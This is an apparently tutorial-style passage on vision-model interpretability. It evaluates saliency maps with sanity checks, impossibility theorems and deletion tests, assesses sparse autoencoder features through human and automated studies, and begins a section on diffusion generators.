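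Integrated gradients can avoid this problem. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, both pixels brighten together. The gradient for each pixel is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Each pixel therefore gets an attribution of $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and the two attributions add up to the difference in score, 1. But from the baseline $(1, 0)$, both pixels get an attribution of 0, the first because it never changes and the second because the score is already at its maximum when it brightens.

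When random masks hide each pixel half the time, the average score is 1 if the first pixel is visible, whether or not the second one is, and 0.5 if the first pixel is hidden. The same holds for the second pixel.

| Method | Value for each pixel | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | A slight change would make no difference |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | The pixels share the rise from darkness equally |
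| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | The score did not rise |
| Random masking | 1 | One visible pixel is enough |

All four results are correct. Someone who reads the first row as "neither pixel matters" has answered a question that the gradient doesn't address.

Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline a purely black pixel always gets 0, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out. Such a map would be a poor way to find out whether the black sheep's wool led to the label "cow." The paper proposes expected gradients, which averages over many baselines drawn from a dataset so that no single color is unimportant by definition.

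### Maps of networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two checks that have since become standard in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Since these labels had nothing to do with the pictures, the new network's maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

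Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation failed. It discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the layers, and its maps hardly changed when the weights became random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided map by the Grad-CAM map, failed for the same reason. Selvaraju and colleagues had introduced this combination because Grad-CAM could locate a cat but left it unclear why the network had labeled it "tiger cat." The combined map showed the cat's stripes. Adebayo and colleagues' results make those stripes weak evidence for the reason behind the label, since the map might show them even if the network's weights were random.

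In the integrated gradients map, a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture. But the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original map's pattern almost as soon as the last layers were random. This change is not visible in a map that shows the size of each value but not its sign.

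Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps, so a viewer who expects a bird's outline to matter will find it in either image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the pictures and the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed. Guided backpropagation's failure in the original test therefore doesn't prove that it ignores the network in every setting. Passing doesn't prove that a map is right either, since a method could respond to the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. It makes sense to run the check on the model and the kind of pictures in question.

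### What a theorem rules out

People usually want to use a map to predict how the model would behave if something in the picture were different. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large group of methods, those that are both complete and linear, cannot guarantee this. Linear means that if a model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its map is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

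A single pixel shows the reason. Consider three models that all score 0 when the pixel is black and 1 when it is fully bright:

$$f_a(x) = x, \qquad f_b(x) = \min(2x,\ 1), \qquad f_c(x) = \min(3x,\ 3 - 2x)$$

Completeness requires the pixel's value to be $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ in each case. But if someone dims the bright pixel slightly, the first score falls, the second stays the same and the third rises, so nobody can tell from the value of 1 how the score will change. The argument is harder with many pixels, but the conclusion is similar. In the worst case, no rule for reading the map predicts how the model responds to a change better than random guessing does.

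This result concerns what can be guaranteed, and a trained network might behave better than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested attributions on image data, where a decision rule based on them did little better than guessing.

Some narrower questions about how a change to the image affects the output can still be answered. If the model is linear, its weights determine the effect of any change. For an infinitesimal change, the gradient gives the effect by definition. For a larger change to a particular region, an investigator can make the change and run the model again, as often as necessary. A map can still help by suggesting what to change.

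The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, Grad-CAM or RISE, because they are not complete. That isn't a reason to prefer them, since it doesn't establish what they do guarantee.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, question these conditions. They show that if a method satisfies completeness, linearity, and the rule that an input with no effect gets a value of 0, its results equal the gradient multiplied by the input, plus a remainder that is small when the model is nearly linear. Their upper bound on the remainder grows with the number of inputs and with how sharply the model bends, so it may be too loose to be useful for a deep network and a photograph. In the two-pixel example, which has a sharp bend, the gradient times the input is 0 and integrated gradients from black gives 0.5.

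They propose to build a method from the bottom up instead. They start with the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside it, and decide what the attribution should be there. Any continuous model is approximately a sum of many such boxes, so its attribution follows by addition. If small changes to the model cause only small changes to the attribution, the result always has the form

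$$\phi_j(x) = \int f(y)\, d\mu_{j,x}(y)$$

This is a weighted sum of the model's outputs for other inputs $y$, and choosing a method amounts to choosing the weights $\mu_{j,x}$. One choice holds pixel $j$ fixed and averages over every possible value of the others. For the two-pixel picture this gives

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 \min(1 + y,\ 1)\, dy = 1$$

the same value as random masking. The framework makes it explicit which comparisons a map rests on. Since it drops completeness, it also escapes the theorem as stated, but it doesn't show that the new maps predict behavior. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's worked-out test of good weights concerns linear models whose important inputs are already known, and those are among the cases that were never in doubt.

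### Deleting the marked pixels

Researchers can test a map without knowing the correct one by changing the picture according to the map and measuring the network's confidence. Petsiuk and colleagues used two such tests, deletion and insertion. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, most important first, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is better. For ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. Part of this lead may come from the setup, because RISE and the deletion test both replace pixels with black.

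These tests measure whether a map marks what the network used, which comparison with people cannot do. In the older pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. If a network recognizes cars by the road beneath them, a map that correctly marks the road would count as a miss.

But a removed pixel has to be replaced with something, and the replacement can itself influence the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region pasted onto a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. For this reason, they started the insertion test from a blurred picture. In the deletion test they still replaced pixels with a constant color, because networks are good at filling in small blurred gaps. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that the score may drop merely because the network has never seen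 a picture damaged in this way.

Deletion and insertion also favor different maps. Deletion starts with the real photograph, so its first and most informative steps use images close to it, while insertion starts with an image far from the photograph. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharply focused maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. Researchers who report only one of the two scores may have picked the one that favors their method.

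In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen measured how much the replacement matters. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into three groups (no lesion, benign and malignant) and ran the deletion test with four kinds of replacement. Three fill a patch with a fixed brightness. The fourth, attention masking, removes the patch from the transformer's self-attention, so it plays no part in the calculation. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better.

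| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest brightness in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that skips the averaging. With black patches, Grad-CAM beats a random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. When the same maps are tested with attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead grows to 0.176.

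Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation to using any fixed brightness value, but their results support this only for black. Filling patches with the scan's own lowest brightness separates the methods almost as well as attention masking does. The study's "black" and "white" were far outside the range of any real scan. A network that splits its confidence evenly among three labels would score about 0.33, so a few black patches were probably enough to ruin the prediction wherever they were placed.

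Which method did best also depended on how the test was run. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on deletion with attention masking, but Rollout did better when only the first 30% of patches counted, and Grad-CAM did better on insertion. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, because the test covered one task and one design, and the classifier was right only 57% of the time. The more useful result is that the scores are sensitive to the replacement value, so a deletion score needs to be compared with the score for a random order, tested with the same replacement.

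### Whether a map helps someone predict the model

Selvaraju and colleagues found that untrained participants who saw their Guided Grad-CAM maps could tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both had made the same predictions. This is useful for choosing between networks, but participants could succeed by preferring the network whose maps looked more sensible, without any idea of what either network would do with a new picture. Adebayo and colleagues later found that Guided Grad-CAM maps were insensitive to randomizing a network's weights.

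Poolpol and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists considered attention-based maps useful. This, too, is a judgment about the maps and doesn't measure whether the radiologists could anticipate the model's errors. Bilodeau and colleagues came closer to testing prediction, and their results were discouraging, but they used a decision rule instead of people. A direct test would resemble the one Borowski and colleagues ran for single channels. One group would study some maps and then predict how the network labels a changed picture, and a second group would make the same predictions without maps. If the two groups did equally well, the maps would not have helped participants predict the network's labels.

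### Where the evidence is, and what it is

Even a perfectly faithful map shows only where the network found the pattern it used, not what that pattern was. In the example of the aircraft's wing, it could have been the wing's shape or its paint. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read heart traces, describes the same ambiguity, since a highlighted wave could matter for its height, its shape or its distance from another wave. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, make the related point that a map can highlight a zebra's stripes without showing whether the network learned them from zebras or from unrelated striped things.

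People tend to resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the network used what they would have used themselves. This is risky when the network may be using something they cannot see. In the experiment with mislabeled dogs and ships, the faint pattern that meant "ship" lay on top of a visible dog. If a map had marked the dog's body, a viewer would probably have concluded that the network was responding to the dog.

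An investigator can find out which pattern mattered by applying the tests for shape, texture and color to the marked region alone, then making the same changes to an unmarked region of equal size for comparison.

A marked region may also be unrelated to the label. Suppose that a watermark of varying brightness $w$ covers an object of brightness $b$. One pixel shows the object through the watermark, so its value is $b + w$, and its neighbor shows only the watermark, with value $w$. If the object's brightness determines the category, the best model subtracts the second pixel from the first:

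$$(b + w) - w = b$$

The gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, so a map of absolute values marks both equally. Yet the watermark is equally common and equally bright in every category. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP among the methods that mark such inputs, which statisticians call suppressors. The map correctly shows that the model uses the watermark. But a doctor who took the marked region for a sign of disease would be wrong, as would an auditor who took it for proof that the model had learned a shortcut.

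In the study of heart traces, the researchers also trained the same design several times from different random starting weights. All the networks performed well, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The researchers see this as a weakness of the maps, but the networks may also differ in what they rely on, since two models can reach the same accuracy using different evidence. In either case, a map from one network is poor evidence about another, even one trained on the same data.

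### What to ask about a map

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from July 2026, trace many disagreements between methods to choices that reports leave unstated. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their taxonomy has five such choices, which translate into questions for anyone who makes or receives a map:

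1. What was the picture compared with? Ask for the baseline, and for a second map with a different one. If black regions could matter, a black baseline is unsuitable.
2. What path led from the baseline to the picture? For the score $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, a straight path gives all the credit to the first input. Switching the inputs on one at a time, and averaging over both orders, gives each of them half.
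3. What stood in for a missing pixel? Black, blur and patches from other photographs can each add evidence of their own.
4. Which altered pictures did the method try? For random masking, this means the size of the cells and the number of masks. A second run with new masks shows how much of the map is noise.
5. If the method passes a total back through the layers, what is the total, and what rule divides it? This applies to methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which hands each layer's share of the score down to the layer before.

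The answers let a reader reproduce the map, but they don't show that it is faithful. To check that, a reader can ask for the same map from a copy of the network with random weights, and for a deletion curve plotted next to the curve for deleting pixels in a random order.

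## Splitting a network's activity into features and checking that people understand them

An investigator can also examine a network's activations to find out what it used in a region that a saliency map marks, such as a bird's wing. Many single units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate these mixed responses into features that each have one meaning. How well they do this is disputed, partly because a feature can seem to have one meaning in a handful of pictures but respond to something else in others.

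### Why one unit can have several meanings

Superposition forces features to share units. Suppose that a layer has two units and stores three features, each as a direction of length 1:

$$\text{water} = (0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad \text{branches} = (0.6,\ -0.8), \qquad \text{feathers} = (-1,\ 0)$$

The numbers are activations relative to the average, so they can be negative. A patch of water at strength 2 produces the activations (1.2, 1.6), and a patch of branches at strength 2 produces (1.2, −1.6). The first unit has the same activation both times. Someone who collected the pictures that activate it most would find a mixture of lakes and trees and might call it a landscape unit. The two units together distinguish the patches, so each feature corresponds to a direction rather than a single unit.

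### Rewriting activations as a few features

An SAE learns a dictionary of such directions from the activations alone, without labels. It usually has many more entries than the layer has units. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used 24,576 entries for CLIP, 32 times the length of its lists of activations. Their SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ of one patch into a list of feature strengths $\mathbf{f}$, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the activations:

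$$\mathbf{f} = \max\big(0,\ W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one direction in the dictionary, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned constants. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss

$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes errors in the approximation. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A common variant, the TopK SAE, instead keeps the $K$ strongest features for each patch and sets the rest to zero.

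In the two-unit example, suppose that the constants are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. For the water patch, the encoder calculates

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{water:} &\quad 0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2\\
\text{branches:} &\quad 0.6 \times 1.2 - 0.8 \times 1.6 = -0.56 \rightarrow 0\\
\text{feathers:} &\quad -1 \times 1.2 = -1.2 \rightarrow 0
\end{aligned}$$

The decoder then returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which is the original. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.2, all of it from the second term.

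A patch that shows water and branches together, each at strength 1, has activations (1.2, 0). Even a perfect encoder that returned both strengths would have a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. But a single dictionary entry for "water with branches," pointing along (1, 0), could rewrite the same patch at strength 1.2 with a loss of only 0.12. If the two often appear together in the training photographs, an entry that mixes them therefore lowers the loss. Several narrow entries can also divide up what people would call one concept. The formula doesn't refer to human concepts, so researchers have to check whether the dictionary entries match them.

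### Turning a feature up or down

Stevens and colleagues test a feature by changing its strength and letting the rest of the network run. The SAE's approximation is imperfect, and simply replacing the activations with it could change the output for reasons unrelated to the feature. So they record the approximation error first and add it back after the change. If the strength of feature $i$ goes from $f_i$ to $f_i'$ and its direction is $\mathbf{d}_i$, the new activations are

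$$\mathbf{x}' = (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) + \hat{\mathbf{x}}' = \mathbf{x} + (f_i' - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The whole operation moves the activations along one direction and leaves everything else in place.

In one example, a classifier built on CLIP labeled a photograph "blue jay." Stevens and colleagues selected the bird's wing, where the pictures that most activated the SAE's strongest feature showed blue feathers. When they turned that feature down, the label changed to "Clark's nutcracker," a similar bird without the blue. They also used DINOv2, a vision model from Meta that learned from pictures without labels or captions, to name the material in each part of a scene. Turning down a "sand" feature everywhere changed the labels of the sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water," while the other labels hardly changed.

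These are individual examples found through an interactive tool, so they don't show how often such a change works. Switching off Sharma's eight aircraft features one at a time changed no labels. The examples are also stronger evidence for the feature's effect than for its name. Even if the feature responds to any blue surface, turning it down would still make the classifier mistake a blue jay for a nutcracker.

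Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned sidewalk at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. When they looked for an equivalent in DINOv2, they found a feature that was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. Someone who had seen only the Brazilian pictures would probably have wrongly called it a Brazil feature.

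### A shortcut in earlier tests with people

Most studies of whether people understand a unit or feature have asked participants to choose between two new photographs, as Borowski and colleagues did. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues suspected that people could choose correctly by elimination (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026). If the weakly activating reference pictures all show corn and one of the new photographs also shows corn, the other is probably the right choice, and a participant can pick it without knowing what the unit responds to.

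A later experiment repeated the test from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* on two networks, but replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the activation ranking. These pictures carry almost no information about the unit, so participants should have scored about 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

The difference between the two baselines matters more than their size because it reverses which network looks easier to understand. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Measured from their own baselines, ResNet-50 gains about 23 percentage points and ViT-B/32 gains more than 26. Knowing what a unit ignores is arguably part of understanding it, but a test that gives one network a higher baseline can't show which of the two is easier to understand.

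### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two open tasks and used them to compare six vision transformers. Two of these, ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S, were supervised, meaning they had learned from labeled photographs. The other four, all the size of ViT-B, were foundation models, which learn from very large collections and serve as a basis for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures with text.

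The features came from a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on each model's last layer, with at most 38 features active per patch. To compare features with similar roles, Colin and colleagues took the same 559 ImageNet photographs for every model and, for each photograph, chose the three features that contributed most to its label. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. They recruited about 440 people and analyzed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

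For each feature, participants saw one synthetic picture and nine photographs that activated it strongly, along with RISE heat maps of where in the photographs it was active. In the first task, which measures localizability, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the second, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, which measures what Colin and colleagues call semanticity.

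The score for a click depends on the heat map of the new photograph. If $p$ is the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for the map's average value, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 70% of the pixels are below average and someone clicks on a pixel that exceeds 91% of the others. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85, or 85 on the scale in the table below. A click on a pixel of average value always scores 50. Random clicks would average slightly below 50 on maps with a few small hot spots (40 in this example), so the scoring doesn't favor features that are active in small areas.

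Descriptions received two scores. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between the description and the most active parts of the nine photographs. It averages 0.19 for descriptions paired with the wrong feature. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Model | Localizability | Localizability, with a different kind of heat map | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
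|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Every foundation model scored below the supervised ViT-B on all three measures of understanding. DINOv2 is the most worrying case because people were most confident that they understood its features but were often wrong. It came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. It would have ranked first if the study had measured only how clear the features seemed to participants.

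It is more certain that the gap exists than how large it is. The "correct" place to click comes from a saliency map, and when Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with another mapping method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, though DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed well behind. The click task also has its own possible shortcut, since an unsure participant can click on the most prominent object. That would help most with models whose important features usually lie on that object, which may include the supervised models because they learned to label objects. ViT-B also came out ahead on the written descriptions, which don't offer quite the same shortcut.

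### What goes with features that people understand

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is independent of capability, because none of their three measures correlated significantly with accuracy on ImageNet or on two tests of dividing a scene into parts. But with only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, and those with one of the other tests from −0.54 to −0.77. These results give no sign that more capable models have clearer features, and they can't rule out that such models have somewhat less clear ones.

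Two properties did correlate with clearer features. One is locality, or how concentrated a feature's activity is in a small part of the picture. Its correlation was 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Viewers can more easily tell what a feature responds to when it is active on a beak than when it is active over half the scene. Han and colleagues had similarly observed that showing the top pictures explains a feature only if its activity is confined to one place. Some of the correlation may come from the method, since RISE maps were used to measure locality, score the clicks and make the crops for plausibility. The agreement score doesn't use the maps, and its correlation with locality was weaker but still strong.

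The other property is coarse agreement with people about which things are alike. Models whose groupings of the THINGS photographs were closer to people's also had clearer features, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.85. On the broad categories in Muttenthaler and colleagues' triplets, the correlations were positive but not significant (0.60 to 0.71). The study found no clear relationship for agreement about fine differences, such as those between two kinds of butterfly, or for relying on the same parts of the picture as people do. These results suggest that training on human groupings, as in AligNet, might also make features easier to understand, but nobody in these studies trained a model to test this. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability, though the two models also differ in other ways.

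### Having a language model explain the features

Tests with people are too slow for dictionaries with thousands of entries. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted an automatic test that researchers had developed for language models:

1. They divided each photograph into a 4-by-4 grid, and a captioning model described every piece.
2. For one feature, they picked the ten photographs that activated it most. A language model received the captions from five of them, with the feature's activation for each piece on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a one-sentence explanation.
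3. The model then received this explanation and captions from the other five photographs and five random ones, and predicted the activation for each piece.
4. The feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

A score of 1 means perfect prediction up to a change of scale. Across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and image collection, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In one combination, the score fell from 0.35 to −0.01 when Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, so the language model was getting information from the correct captions.

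They also compared the score with human performance. Sixteen people explained two features, one for branches and one for water, and predicted their activations in new pictures. The language model did better than the average person on both (0.66 against 0.51 for branches, and 0.88 against 0.63 for water). Pictures that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the model, with a correlation of 0.62. But this correlation comes from 14 pictures and two features that are easy to name, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so it is weak support for using the score on thousands of less obvious features.

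A high-scoring explanation can still be incomplete, as one of their examples shows. The language model explained a feature as a response to green vegetation, and the explanation scored 0.76. But in the captions it had received, a piece showing a leaf and a piece showing blue sky with white clouds both had an activation of 6. Unless the caption was wrong, the explanation left out something that activated the feature just as strongly. The correlation was still high because vegetation predicted the activations of most pieces well.

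Chiaburu and colleagues compared this score with six standard measures, including how well the SAE approximates the activations, how few features are active and how similar the pictures that activate each feature are. The approximations were all good, accounting for at least 89% of the variation, but the features were often hard to explain. The automatic score didn't correlate strongly with any of the other measures. Whether the SAE helped could also depend on the measure. For DINOv2's last layer, the SAE's features scored lower than the original units on similarity (0.050 against 0.060) but higher on the automatic score (0.35 against 0.28).

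These results are good evidence against relying on any single measure, but weaker evidence about vision SAEs in general, because most of the SAEs tested were hardly sparse. In one of the three types, about half of all features were active at a time. In another, about 20% were active, or some 2,400 features per patch. Only the third type, with about 100 active features, resembled the SAEs in Colin and colleagues' study, and it had the highest average scores in most combinations. The captions were often generic, which may also have lowered the scores.

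### Comparing with a random dictionary

A few good-looking features in a large dictionary don't show that the SAE has learned anything, because among thousands of random directions, some will happen to respond mostly to birds or to water. Saliency maps from networks with random weights raised the same concern, and the remedy is similar.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models while keeping part of each SAE random. In one version, the dictionary directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. Its features scored 0.88 on an automatic test of explanations, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained SAE. The two SAEs did about equally well at editing facts in the model's output.

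The directions could move further than "slightly" suggests, because they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a direction can meet this condition and still have a learned component of 0.6, which is far from random. When the directions couldn't move at all, the SAE explained much less of the variation (0.58 against 0.85 in one comparison) and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, against 0.72 to 0.74 for normal training. But it and the normal SAE both scored 0.70 on a test of whether single features can identify topics and other concepts, so a good score on that test is weak evidence that training found anything.

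Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common, while the TopK type recovered 43%. Real activations may have a different structure, but a rare cue, such as one photographer's watermark, could be missing from a dictionary even if the network uses it.

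### Comparing with concepts that people have labeled

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, brought random baselines to image models and added a human standard. They used bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. For each label, they looked for the feature whose activity matched it best. Their measure combines precision $P$, the share of pictures activating the feature that have the label, and recall $R$, the share of pictures with the label that activate the feature:

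$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a feature named "striped belly" is active on 20 of the 200 pictures that show a striped belly, and on no others. Every picture that activates it fits the name, so precision is 1, but recall is 0.1 and $F_1$ is only 0.18. Someone who looks only at the pictures that activate the feature most strongly would not see the 180 it misses.

Because an SAE may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for the belly, Klotz and colleagues also matched small groups of features to each label. Groups matched better than single features for every type of SAE, but still did much worse than a simple classifier trained on the same activations with the labels. So the information was in the network, but the SAEs hadn't separated it into the pieces that people had named.

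A match can also be a coincidence, for instance if striped birds usually sit on reeds. To check, Klotz and colleagues had an image generator change one thing in a photograph, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, or remove an object from a scene. After screening, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They then calculated

$$T = \Delta_{\text{added}} - \Delta_{\text{removed}}$$

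where each $\Delta$ is the average change in whether the matching features are active. If the "spotted" features turn on in 40 of 100 pairs and the "plain" features turn off in 30, $T$ is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

$T$ was close to zero for SAEs with random weights and for random activations, and clearly higher for trained SAEs. The matching scores also passed this check, which suggests that the vision SAEs had learned something about these concepts. Some popular measures failed the check. The similarity measure that Chiaburu and colleagues had used hardly differed between trained and random SAEs, and a measure of whether pictures keep the same neighbors was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

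Larger dictionaries were not reliably better. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, matching improved up to 2,048 entries, but $T$ peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. With more entries, there were more chances to match an attribute to something that merely appeared alongside it. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, though the best size probably depends on how many photographs the SAE learns from and how varied they are.

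The labels also limit this test. A feature that matches none of the 312 attributes may be meaningless, or it may respond to something real that nobody labeled. Faint patterns like those in Ilyas and colleagues' mislabeled photographs would be real but unlabeled, and they are among the things an investigator most wants to find.

### When a name fits only the top examples

A feature is usually named after the pictures that activate it most, so the name can be wrong in two ways. The feature may also respond to other things at lower activations, as the vegetation feature did with the sky, or it may stay inactive on pictures that fit the name. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the second problem in a language model by generating new texts similar to those that activated a feature. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability,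 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth. People judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals. The problem was more common in wider SAEs.

One cause is that a narrow feature can take over part of a broader one. In an image model, a "bird" feature might stay inactive on blue jays because the dictionary also has a "blue jay" feature, and training favors using one feature over two. Rating only the regions where a feature is active can't reveal such gaps. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) rates features from 1 to 10 by whether the active regions in seven rows of examples show the same thing. It also compares each feature with outlines of labeled objects, which can reveal the places the feature missed.

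The dictionary also depends on the SAE's random starting point. When Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each model from a different start, between 50% (CLIP) and 84% (DINOv2) of the original features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Leaving out the features without a counterpart changed the models' localizability by at most 3.3 points, so this variation doesn't undermine the comparison between models. It matters more for a claim about a single feature, which may not appear when the SAE is retrained.

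Suppose a report attributes the label "blue jay" to a "blue feathers" feature. A reader can check the name by asking for photographs that activate the feature moderately and photographs of blue feathers that don't activate it at all. The investigator can also recolor the bird gray and, in another picture, paint a car blue. Turning the feature down for the original photograph shows whether the label depends on it, provided that moving the activations equally far in other directions affects the label less. If turning the feature down changes the label, but the feature is also active on the blue car, "blue" is a better name, and the report still provides no evidence that the classifier recognized feathers.

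## Reading a generator's internal states while it makes an image

A classifier returns one label, so a researcher can weaken one of its internal features and see whether the label changes. A generated picture has many details to explain. For example, the prompt "a cat on a sofa" might produce a tabby at the left end of a blue sofa, with a lamp behind it. The prompt accounts for the cat and the sofa, but not for the cat's position, the sofa's color or the lamp. Because a diffusion model builds its picture over many steps, researchers can also ask when each detail was settled and try to change it partway through.

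### Four things to vary

Besides the prompt, the starting noise and the model's weights, the picture depends on a setting called guidance. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, give the formula as

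$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$ the prediction without it and $w$ the strength of guidance, 7.5 in their experiments. If the two predictions for one number are 0.34 and 0.30, the program uses 0.30 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.60. A weak association between a word and a visual detail can therefore have a large effect on the picture.

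If the program adds no fresh noise, a second run with the same four ingredients and the same technical settings gives the same picture. An investigator can then change one ingredient at a time.

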